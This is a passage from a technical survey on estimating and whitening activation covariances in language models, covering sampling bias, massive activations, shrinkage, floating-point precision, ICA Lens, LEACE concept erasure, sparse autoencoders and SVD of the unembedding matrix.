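$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

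The bias thus depends on how $N$ compares with the true participation ratio, and the width matters only through its effect on that ratio. If the true value is 50, then 16,384 tokens give an estimate of 49.8. Small eigenvalues hardly affect the participation ratio, so it can stop changing as tokens accumulate before the whole spectrum has settled. The approximation assumes that all the vectors have about the same length, which is often false for language models.

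Chun and colleagues also correct the bias directly. For data with mean zero, the sum of squared entries can be written as an average over all pairs of tokens:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Sigma_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{s,t}(x_s \cdot x_t)^2$$

The pairs include each token with itself, which contributes $\lVert x_t\rVert^4$, or about $4{,}096^2$ in the example. Those $N$ terms produce the whole surplus of 1,024. The corrected estimator averages only over pairs of distinct tokens, both here and in the numerator. When the mean is known, a streaming program can make the correction by keeping one more running total, the sum of $\lVert x_t\rVert^4$. Estimating the mean from the same data adds more terms, which the paper gives in full. The amount of computation stays of the same order.

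Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using the last-token hidden states of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, while the corrected one changed little. The uncorrected ratio still roughly tracked the rise and fall of dimension across layers, so comparing layers at equal $N$ is safer than relying on the absolute values.

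Noise can also raise the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) represents each vocabulary token by its average state over several contexts. Each average still contains noise of about equal size in every direction, which adds a multiple of the identity to the covariance and makes the data look higher-dimensional. The size of that noise varied by a factor of 700 across the training runs that the paper compares, so the bias could create an apparent difference between models. The paper therefore splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between the averages from each half. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it adds nothing to this covariance on average.

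### Tokens from the same document

In all these formulas, the sample size is the number of independent tokens. Neighboring tokens are not independent, because they share a topic, a language and a style, and attention copies information from earlier positions into later ones. A thousand tokens from one legal contract therefore provide less information about $\Sigma_*$ than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents. Jha and Reagen still follow the common practice of flattening a batch of text sequences into one list and treating each token as an independent sample.

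Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. If each document supplies $m$ tokens, the effective sample size is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, between two tokens of the same document, of the quantity being averaged, which for a covariance matrix is the product of two centered coordinates. Suppose a million tokens come from 977 documents of 1,024 tokens each. The effective number of tokens is about 89,000 if $\rho = 0.01$ and about 9,700 if $\rho = 0.1$. For $\Sigma_*$ equal to the identity at width 4,096, the Marchenko–Pastur limits widen from 0.88–1.13 for independent tokens to about 0.62–1.47 at $\rho = 0.01$ and 0.12–2.72 at $\rho = 0.1$.

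Both values of $\rho$ are illustrations, and no single value fits a whole layer because $\rho$ depends on the direction. Projections onto a direction that separates French from English text stay almost constant throughout a document, so the effective sample size for that direction is close to the number of documents. The effective sample size is reduced much less for a direction that separates commas from nouns, because the projections change from token to token.

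The remedy is to use more documents. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) run the model on up to 1,024 tokens from each of the roughly 10,000 documents in Pile-10k, then draw a million positions at random. That is about 100 positions per document, so with $\rho = 0.01$ the effective sample size is about 500,000. Discarding most of the tokens in a fixed set of documents saves storage but adds no information.

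Error bars should also keep tokens from the same document together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) computes confidence intervals by resampling whole articles instead of single tokens. It uses this method to compare learned features, but the method also works for covariances. An analyst can divide the documents into 20 groups, keep separate running totals for each group, and recombine randomly chosen groups. At width 4,096, the 20 matrices take 1.3 GB. The intervals show how unstable an eigenvalue estimate is, but they do not remove its bias.

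### Massive activations

In most language models, a few tokens have activations hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced these "massive activations" in Qwen3-4B to a single early layer, where the first token's vector suddenly grows. In the middle layers that follow, this vector keeps nearly the same length and direction, whatever the text is about. Most of its length lies in a few coordinates.

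Because a covariance is an average of squares, such tokens count far beyond their number. If a share $f$ of the tokens is $R$ times as long as the others and they all point the same way, their direction holds about

$$\frac{fR^2}{fR^2 + 1 - f}$$

of the variance. One token in 128 with 100 times the usual length accounts for 98.7%.

Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal direction in the middle layers of several models, using about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for each:

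| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position is a common precaution, but it fails in several of the models in the table. The same Llama model also behaves differently when the analyst omits the special token that normally opens a text (third row). A cutoff on vector length is more dependable. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan discarded vectors more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the tokens, about one per 128-token passage, and reduced the leading share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of ten and twenty times the median removed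 the same percentage, so the long vectors are well separated from the rest in that layer. In a late layer, however, the highest cutoff removed nothing and the leading share stayed at 75%.

The participation ratio changes just as sharply. It cannot exceed 1.01 when one direction holds 99.7% of the variance, and it must be at least 34 when the largest share is 2.9%. Keeping or dropping fewer than one token in a hundred therefore has a much larger effect than the 20% bias in the Marchenko–Pastur example.

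Passage length also affects the result, because each new passage usually adds another massive token. On Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan found a leading share of 88% with 128-token passages, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. Two studies of the same layer can therefore disagree solely because their passages differ in length. Massive activations may also explain the low spectral entropy of middle layers, which researchers had attributed to representations in general. The 2025 paper *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* identifies these activations as the main cause.

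Analysts have several ways to limit the influence of these tokens:

- Excluding them gives the covariance of ordinary tokens, which is a different population.
- Clipping shortens long vectors to a maximum length. In the example above, a limit of five times the usual length reduces the massive tokens' share of the variance from 98.7% to 16%.
- Scaling every vector to length 1, as Liu and Han do before whitening, reduces that share to about 1%, but it also discards all differences in length between ordinary tokens.

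Liu and Han scale the vectors because their method, independent component analysis, often fails to converge on raw activations. With a million tokens from GPT-2 Small, it met their strict convergence test in two of 12 layers without scaling and in eight with it. But convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. The method converged in nine layers with only 1,000 scaled vectors, barely more than the model's 768 coordinates.

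Classical robust estimators are a poor fit for this problem. Maronna's M-estimators, a standard family, give less weight to tokens far from the center, measuring distance relative to the current covariance estimate. Massive tokens inflate the variance in their own direction so much that they no longer look distant. If one in every 128 tokens sits at the same faraway point, the squared distance of those tokens cannot exceed 127, whereas the average over all tokens is 4,096. Such estimators can fail once outliers make up about $1/(d+1)$ of the sample, which is 0.02% when $d = 4{,}096$. They also need repeated passes over the data, because every weight depends on the latest estimate.

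Massive activations play a real part in the model's computation, so removing them has drawbacks. When Delisle and Tan deleted the dominant direction from the output of one early feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats per token. Deleting a random direction had no visible effect. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each activation from a few learned directions, on GPT-2 activations with the longest vectors removed. These autoencoders did slightly better than usual on ordinary tokens, but their squared error over all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance. Similarly, a covariance matrix estimated from filtered tokens is suitable for studying how ordinary words differ, but it should not be applied to the tokens that the filter removed.

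### Shrinkage toward the identity

When more text is unavailable, an analyst can trade some bias for less noise. The statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed mixing the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity:

$$\Sigma_{\text{LW}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\, m I, \qquad m = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}$$

The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ moves to $(1-\alpha)\lambda + \alpha m$, closer to the average $m$. The weight $\alpha$ comes from the data. For centered vectors $x_t$,

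$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\beta^2}{\delta^2}\right), \quad \delta^2 = \lVert \Sigma - mI\rVert_F^2, \quad \beta^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert x_t x_t^{\top} - \Sigma\rVert_F^2$$

The quantity $\delta^2$ measures how far the sample matrix is from a multiple of the identity, and $\beta^2$ estimates how much of that distance is sampling noise. In the Marchenko–Pastur example with 16,384 tokens, both are about 1,024, so the weight is close to 1 and the estimator returns almost exactly the identity, which is the true covariance. Computing $\beta^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_t\lVert x_t\rVert^4 - \frac{1}{N}\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2$ takes little compute, because the only quantity it needs besides $\Sigma$ is the sum of fourth powers that also corrects the participation ratio.

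Real activations are less favorable. This formula for $\alpha$ minimizes the expected squared error over all entries, which depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, but shrinkage distorts the small ones. Suppose again that one token in 128 is massive, 100 times as long as the others, and that the sample has 16,384 tokens of width 4,096. The formula gives a weight of only 0.8%. But the massive tokens have raised the average eigenvalue $m$ to about 79 times the average for ordinary tokens, so shrinkage adds about 60% of an average ordinary eigenvalue to every direction. Directions with much less variance than that end up with nearly equal estimated variances, and whitening then treats them as if they had equal variance in the data. Filtering out long vectors first avoids this. With a million tokens the effect is small, because the weight falls in proportion to $1/N$.

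The formula for $\beta^2$ assumes independent samples, but tokens within a document are dependent, so on long documents the formula underestimates the noise and the estimator shrinks too little.

A single weight also corrects a steep spectrum only crudely. Bun and colleagues review "rotationally invariant" estimators, which keep the sample eigenvectors and adjust each eigenvalue separately. A simple version, which needs no theory, is to compute eigenvectors from half of the documents and measure the variance along each of them in the other half. In the identity example, a direction with an apparent variance of 2.25 would have a held-out variance near 1. This corrects the variances but leaves the eigenvectors as noisy as before.

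### Rounding in 16, 32 and 64 bits

Rounding can damage a covariance even when the sample is ample. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant bits, so a small term added to a large running total may vanish. Adding ones to a total shows where each format fails:

| Format | Significant bits | Total stops growing at | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
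| float16 | 11 | 2,048 | 65,504 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.8 million | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float64 | 53 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Neither float16 nor bfloat16 is usable for the running totals. In float16, the square of any coordinate of 256 or more overflows, and massive activations can easily be that large. GPUs usually sum the products within a matrix multiplication in 32 bits, even when the inputs are 16-bit, so the problems arise when the result is stored in 16 bits and added to the total.

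The one-pass formula $S/N - \mu\mu^{\top}$ needs even more precision. Rounding a total with relative error $u$ produces a relative error of about $u(1+\mu^2/\sigma^2)$ in the variance of a coordinate with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For the earlier example, with mean 1,000 and variance 0.01, this error is about 600% in float32 and one part in 100 million in float64.

Large means are common in practice. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of hidden states in OPT 6.7B. The variance is widely spread, with 3,477 principal directions needed to cover 98% of it, so the high cosine must come mainly from a shared mean. If the vectors have similar lengths, the squared length of that mean is about 99 times the total variance, and the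 subtraction loses two of the roughly seven decimal digits in float32, or more in coordinates where the mean is concentrated.

Subtracting a fixed vector from every token before accumulating avoids most of the loss of precision. The mean of the first batch is a good choice. A constant shift does not change the covariance, and totals from different texts can still be added if they use the same shift.

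No method of accumulation can restore digits that the model has already rounded away. Near 1,000, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so a coordinate that varies by 0.1 may become constant after rounding. Measuring such small variances requires running the model itself in higher precision. For a layer-by-layer analysis of Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan ran the model in float32 and computed the centered covariance in float64.

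Rounding also affects the eigendecomposition, where a standard routine makes errors comparable to the rounding unit (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in float32) times the largest eigenvalue. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the first direction holds 99.87% of the variance and the other 3,583 share the rest, averaging $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ of the total each. That average is about six times the rounding unit, so float32 eigenvalues below it may be mostly rounding error, and some may come out negative. Storing the matrix in float64 takes 134 MB at width 4,096. Where 64-bit arithmetic is slow, as on consumer graphics cards, a program can multiply each shifted batch in float32 and add the product to a float64 total.

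## Whitening and the inverse square root of a covariance matrix

Distances between activations depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance. Whitening removes this imbalance by applying a matrix $W$ that gives the data the identity matrix as its covariance:

$$z = W(x-\mu), \qquad W\Sigma W^{\top} = I$$

Whitening a single coordinate means dividing it by its standard deviation. When there are many coordinates, the whitening matrix $W$ acts as an inverse square root of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It shrinks high-variance directions and stretches low-variance ones, and a finite sample tends to underestimate the variances of those low-variance directions.

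### One covariance matrix, many whitening maps

Suppose that $\Sigma$ has no zero eigenvalues. Then $W$ is invertible, and rearranging the condition gives $W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$. This equation has infinitely many solutions. To see how they are related, take two whitening matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and let $R = W_2W_1^{-1}$. Since $\Sigma = W_1^{-1}W_1^{-\top}$,

$$RR^{\top} = W_2\,W_1^{-1}W_1^{-\top}\,W_2^{\top} = W_2\Sigma W_2^{\top} = I$$

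So $W_2 = RW_1$, where $R$ is orthogonal, meaning it rotates the space and may also reflect it. Conversely, $RW_1$ whitens the data for every orthogonal $R$. Whitening is therefore unique only up to a rotation or reflection. At width 4,096, $W$ has 16.8 million entries, and the covariance determines only about half of its degrees of freedom.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, compare five ways of choosing the rotation. Three are common in work on language models:

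- PCA whitening, $W = \Lambda^{-1/2}Q^{\top}$, rotates the data onto the eigenvectors and scales each coordinate to variance 1.
- ZCA whitening, $W = Q\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^{\top} = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, also rotates the result back. ZCA stands for zero-phase component analysis. Of all whitening maps, it moves the centered data least in mean squared distance.
- Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix. If $\Sigma = CC^{\top}$ with $C$ lower triangular, then $W = C^{-1}$ whitens the data, and the result depends on the order of the coordinates. (Kessy and colleagues factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead, which gives a different triangular map.)

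The remaining two apply PCA or ZCA whitening after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

In the four-token example from the first section, the three maps send the centered tokens $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ to different places:

| Version | $(3,1)$ becomes | $(1,3)$ becomes | Length of each | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| ZCA | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 0 |
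| Cholesky | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.45, 1.34) | 1.41 | 0 |

The last two columns agree because $(Wu)^{\top}(Wv) = u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$ for every whitening matrix $W$. These inner products determine lengths, distances, cosines and nearest neighbors, so those agree too. Individual coordinates depend on the choice of $W$, so a claim that "coordinate 17 responds to French", or that whitened activations are sparse, holds only for a particular rotation.

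The agreement also requires the same $W$ for both vectors. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) match natural-language comments to pieces of code after whitening the two sets separately, so the cosine between a comment and a piece of code depends on both rotations. ZCA is a sensible choice here because it keeps each set close to its original coordinates, whereas two separate PCA whitenings would rotate the sets onto unrelated axes.

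### The condition number and the ridge term

If a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, whitening multiplies the component along the first eigenvector by $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ and the component along the second by $1/\sqrt{0.01} = 10$. The condition number of $\Sigma$, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, is 10,000. The condition number of the whitening matrix $W$ is $10/0.1 = 100$, the square root of that of $\Sigma$.

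Suppose two tokens differ by 10 in the first direction, and measurement noise shifts one of them by 0.1 in the second. After whitening, both differences have length 1, so the noise contributes as much to the distance as the real difference does. Whitening preserves the signal-to-noise ratio within each direction but gives the noisy direction far more weight.

Adding a ridge term $\tau$ to every eigenvalue before taking the root limits the amplification:

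$$W_\tau = Q(\Lambda + \tau I)^{-1/2}Q^{\top}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the first factor barely changes, while the second falls from 10 to $1/\sqrt{0.11} \approx 3.0$, so the noise now has length 0.3. The ridge term also reduces the effect of errors in the eigenvalue. If a small sample gave 0.0025 instead of 0.01, the factor without a ridge term would double to 20, but with $\tau = 0.1$ it would rise only to 3.1.

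With the ridge term $\tau$, the result is no longer white. A direction with variance $\lambda$ ends up with variance $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$, which is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is much larger than $\tau$, one half when they are equal, and 0.09 for the second direction here. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020), a study of images, describes the ridge term as a low-pass filter and mentions the harsher alternative of keeping only the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

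The ridge term can matter a lot in code search. Diera and colleagues score a model by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right piece of code always comes first. On the programming language Go, CodeBERT, a model of width 768, scored 0.002 both before whitening and after whitening without a ridge term, but about 0.25 with the best ridge term. The three base models in the study (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and Code Llama) did best with $\tau$ at 0.1 or 0.01, while a version of CodeBERT trained for code search did best at 0.0001. The researchers fitted the whitening on the test sets and reported the best $\tau$ for each case, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

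Those values of $\tau$ don't transfer to other models, because multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. Analysts therefore often set $\tau$ as a fraction of the largest or the average eigenvalue. Massive activations inflate both, so the median eigenvalue is a safer reference. The analyst can check the choice of $\tau$ by whitening activations from held-out documents. If the variance along a direction comes out well above $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$, the estimated variance for that direction was too low and $\tau$ should be larger. If a conclusion changes when $\tau$ changes tenfold, it depends on low-variance directions.

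### Four ways to compute it

An analyst who needs only whitened distances or cosines can skip the matrix $W$ and compute $u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$ by solving $\Sigma y = v$. An explicit whitening map is necessary when the analysis uses the whitened coordinates themselves. The table compares the main methods for a matrix of width $n$, with counts for $n = 4{,}096$.

| Method | Operations | At width 4,096 | How it fails |
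|---|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition | up to $\frac{14}{3}n^3$ | 320 billion | Rounding makes tiny eigenvalues wrong or negative |
| Cholesky factorization | $\frac{1}{3}n^3$ | 23 billion | Stops if $\Sigma$ is not numerically positive definite |
| Pseudoinverse | as for eigendecomposition, less if $N < n$ | 320 billion or less | Result jumps as the cutoff passes an eigenvalue |
| Newton–Schulz, 15 steps | $6n^3$ per step | 6.2 trillion | Slow at high condition numbers; diverges on negative eigenvalues |

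**Eigendecomposition** produces the PCA map directly, and one more matrix product gives the ZCA map. It also provides the spectrum, which helps in choosing $\tau$. It is slower than a matrix multiplication, although *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) equates the computation they require. Both operation counts grow with $n^3$, but a multiplication takes only $2n^3$ operations and runs much closer to a GPU's full speed. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest eigenvalue is accurate to about 0.06% when the condition number is 10,000, but it could be off by more than half when the condition number is 10 million.

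**Cholesky factorization** takes about a fourteenth of the arithmetic. To whiten a vector, the program solves $Cz = x-\mu$ by substitution, finding one unknown at a time, in about $n^2$ operations. Solving $\Sigma y = v$ takes two such passes. The factorization stops if it would have to take the square root of a negative number, which is a warning that $\Sigma$ needs a ridge term. A badly conditioned matrix may still factor without error and give inaccurate results.

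**The pseudoinverse** handles a matrix with zero eigenvalues, such as a covariance matrix estimated from fewer tokens than coordinates. It inverts the $r$ eigenvalues above a cutoff and sets the rest to zero, so the whitened data has $r$ dimensions. The scaling factor is largest for eigenvalues just above the cutoff and zero for those below it. When $N$ is small, the program can obtain the same map from the singular value decomposition of $X_c$, which is more accurate because the condition number of $X_c$ is the square root of that of $\Sigma$.

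There is a worse problem when $N$ centered vectors span $N-1$ dimensions, as they usually do when $N \le d$. If the analyst keeps all the non-zero eigenvalues, the whitened vectors $Z$ satisfy

$$ZZ^{\top} = N I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Every vector then has squared length $N-1$, and every pair has dot product $-1$, so all the points are equally far apart, whatever the original data looked like. Fully whitening the 1,494 jailbreak prompts that Kang and colleagues ran through Mistral-7B would therefore erase every difference in distance between them.

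**Newton–Schulz iteration** uses only matrix products. It first divides $\Sigma$ by a number $s$ at least as large as the top eigenvalue, then repeats three products:

$$Y_0 = \Sigma/s,\quad Z_0 = I,\quad T_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(3I - Z_kY_k),\quad Y_{k+1} = Y_kT_k,\quad Z_{k+1} = T_kZ_k$$

The matrix $Z_k$ approaches $\sqrt{s}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Each step multiplies the scaling of a low-variance direction by at most 1.5, so the directions with the smallest eigenvalues converge last. For eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, with $s = 100$, reaching 32-bit accuracy takes about 15 steps, or 12 with a ridge term of 0.1. At width 4,096, a GPU that sustains 20 trillion operations per second would finish 15 steps in about 0.3 seconds. Stopping early limits the amplification of directions with small eigenvalues, much as a ridge term does. Rounding can produce a slightly negative eigenvalue, which grows in magnitude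 at every step until the iteration overflows.

For a large corpus, the choice of method has little effect on the total time. Multiplying a million token vectors by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 34 trillion operations, about a hundred times as many as the eigendecomposition.

### ICA Lens: choosing the rotation

Every rotation of whitened data has the same covariance, so analysts need another criterion to choose meaningful axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) picks the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian. Sums of many independent quantities tend toward a Gaussian distribution, so a coordinate that mixes several sources should be more Gaussian than the sources. A coordinate that is near zero for most tokens and large for a few is far from Gaussian, and people can often tell what those tokens have in common.

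The resulting axes can be reproducible. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA separately to word vectors in seven languages, with 50,000 words in each, and matched the axes across languages by their correlations over translated words. Axes for first names, ships, country names, plants and meals appeared in every language. PCA axes from the same whitened data matched much less clearly.

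Liu and Han developed ICA Lens to do this for language models. They fitted it to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million length-1 activations per layer. If fewer than 95% of a layer's components stabilized, they halved the number of components and tried again. The 95% rule accepted ten of GPT-2's 12 layers at the first attempt, two more than the stricter rule.

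To test whether people could interpret the components, an annotator examined 50 random ones from each of the three models and labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence, using labels such as "Turkish language" or "refer to a spokesperson". A second annotator tested each label by writing new prompts that should or should not activate the component. These tests fully supported 121 labels and partially supported the other six. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show how many randomly rotated directions would also have received convincing labels.

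The benchmark results are better evidence that the rotation matters. In sparse probing, where a classifier detects a concept from a few coordinates, ICA beat PCA in all three models and was competitive with published sparse autoencoders. In another test, Liu and Han disabled the features most closely tied to one class and measured whether classifiers for other classes also got worse. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when only a few features were disabled, but the autoencoders matched or beat it as the number grew. ICA can find at most $d$ components, far fewer than the number of features the autoencoders learn.

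### LEACE: erasing a concept with the least change

Closed-form concept erasure uses whitening in a way that doesn't depend on the rotation. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It changes activations so that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, and of all linear maps with a shift that achieve this, it moves the activations least in mean squared distance. The method whitens the data, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and reverses the whitening. For a concept with a single yes-or-no label, let $c$ be the vector of covariances between the label and each activation coordinate. The three steps reduce to

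$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\,c$$

Suppose only the first of the four example tokens, $(3,1)$ after centering, expresses the concept. Then $c$ points along $(3,1)$. LEACE moves $(3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ to the origin and leaves $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$ in place. The labeled token and the average of the other three now coincide, so the linear signal is gone. A perpendicular projection that removes the direction $(3,1)$ also erases the signal, but it moves all four tokens. Its mean squared change is 6.8, compared with 5 for LEACE.

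The formula contains $\Sigma^{-1}$ but no square root, so one Cholesky factorization and one linear solve are enough. Adding a ridge term, which replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \tau I$, still reduces the covariance between the output and the label to zero, because the fraction in the formula cancels for any positive definite matrix. The only loss is the guarantee of least change, and as $\tau$ grows, LEACE approaches the perpendicular projection.

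Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and a classifier could still predict people's occupations almost as well as before. They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA and Pythia models. This damaged next-word prediction far more than removing random directions did, which suggests that the models use the information. The method guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the removed concept, so a nonlinear one may still recover it.

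### Does whitening harm classification?

Several studies from 2021 onward reported that whitening sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences, made the cosines between them agree better with human judgments of similarity. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested whether whitening also helped classification by training linear classifiers on embeddings from eight models, using seven datasets.

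Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations. (According to the text, there were no exceptions, but the results table shows one small rise.) The average loss was about 3 percentage points for BERT (width 768), 7 for an OpenAI embedding model (width 1,536) and 15 for LLaMA (width 4,096). On sentence similarity, whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but hurt several models fine-tuned to produce embeddings.

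An invertible linear map preserves the information that a linear classifier uses. If a classifier has weights $w$ on $x$, the weights $W^{-\top}w$ give the same scores on $Wx$, apart from a constant. The losses must therefore come from how the classifier learns from limited data, or from a whitening map that is not invertible in practice.

The sample sizes suggest that both played a part. Two of the datasets have 3,777 and 1,513 samples, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a LLaMA embedding, and the published algorithm has no ridge term. If the whitening is computed from all the samples, including the test set, all the points end up equally far apart, and a classifier has nothing to generalize from. On the smaller dataset, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, whitened LLaMA embeddings scored 66.8%. About two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering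 "yes" would do about as well.

A shortage of samples cannot explain every loss, since BERT's score fell by 2 points on a dataset with about 14 samples per coordinate. Forooghi and colleagues also report that five versions of whitening led to the same conclusion. But their printed formulas for the two correlation-based versions omit the division by the standard deviations, and without that step the output is not white. The error may be only in the write-up.

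The code-search study appeared later the same year and found more mixed results. Whitening without a ridge term often helped the base versions of CodeBERT and Code Llama. Diera and colleagues say that it usually hurt CodeT5+ and the fine-tuned CodeBERT, but in their tables the fine-tuned CodeBERT's score fell only for Go and rose for the other five languages. With a well-chosen ridge term, whitening helped or made no difference in every case they report. These results don't overturn the finding about classification, because search relies on cosines.

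### Sparse autoencoders trained on whitened activations

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) provides evidence closer to classification. They trained sparse autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using one middle layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The settings they list make 20 matched pairs, each with one autoencoder trained with PCA whitening and one without. The ReLU autoencoders penalize the total size of the active features, while the Top-K autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active.

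| Measure | ReLU, before → after | Top-K, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |

Whitening improved sparse probing, a classification task, by more than 5 points for both the ReLU and Top-K autoencoders. Whitening can therefore help classification when it changes which features an autoencoder learns. The other gains are less impressive than they first appear. The paper reports a 372% improvement for the ReLU autoencoder in targeted probe perturbation, a test that disables the features tied to one class, but the score started near zero and still finished below that of the ordinary Top-K autoencoder. The changes in the middle two rows for Top-K were not statistically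 significant.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction got worse because whitening gives noisy directions equal importance. This is less clear because they reversed the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so mistakes in low-variance directions still add little to that error. They estimated the covariance for Gemma from 32,768 activations, or 14 per coordinate, so sampling error in the small eigenvalues may also have made reconstruction worse.

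The most recent test comes from Delisle and Tan, who compared whitening with other kinds of preprocessing in four models. They estimated the covariance from 200,000 activations, trained Top-K autoencoders with three random seeds, and measured reconstruction in the original units. Because massive activations dominate the total variance, they also measured the error outside the first principal direction:

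| Model | Error outside first direction, standard → whitened | Model's loss, standard → whitened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% → 13.4% | 4.114 → 4.136 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 22.1% → 21.8% | 3.196 → 3.202 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% → 19.6% | 2.505 → 2.465 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8% → 20.0% | 3.042 → 3.041 |

The loss is the language model's prediction error when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Only Qwen improved substantially. Total reconstruction error rose in all four models, and the comparison did not test whether the whitened features were easier to interpret.

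Qwen's result probably has little to do with full whitening. The ridge term was $10^{-4}$ times the largest eigenvalue, and the first direction holds 99.87% of the variance. This made the ridge term about 280 times the average of the other 3,583 eigenvalues, and at most 13 of them could exceed it. The transformation therefore reduced the dominant direction but left the relative variances of most others almost unchanged. In Gemma, the ridge term was close to the average of the other eigenvalues, so the transformation came closer to full whitening, but it brought no clear benefit.

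A much simpler method, which requires one eigenvector and no inverse square root, did about as well on Qwen. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. With the same number of coefficients per activation, the error outside that direction was 20.2% and the loss was 2.465.

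## Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix

An analyst can study the unembedding matrix $W_U$ without running any text through the model, but has to cope with its size. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 256,000 tokens and a hidden width of 3,584, the relevant matrices differ enormously in size:

| Matrix | Shape | Size in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| $W_U$ | 256,000 × 3,584 | 3.7 GB |
| $W_U W_U^{\top}$ (token by token) | 256,000 × 256,000 | 262 GB |
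| $W_U^{\top} W_U$ (coordinate by coordinate) | 3,584 × 3,584 | 51 MB |

The singular value decomposition factors the unembedding matrix as $W_U = USP^{\top}$. The columns of $P$, the right singular vectors, are directions in the space of hidden states. Each column of $U$ holds every token's loading on the corresponding direction in $P$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how much $W_U$ amplifies a hidden state along direction $i$, with every token counted equally.

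### The small side of a tall matrix

The 51 MB matrix already contains the directions and the singular values, and a program can build it from blocks of rows $W_b$:

$$W_U^{\top}W_U = PS^2P^{\top} = \sum_b W_b^{\top}W_b$$

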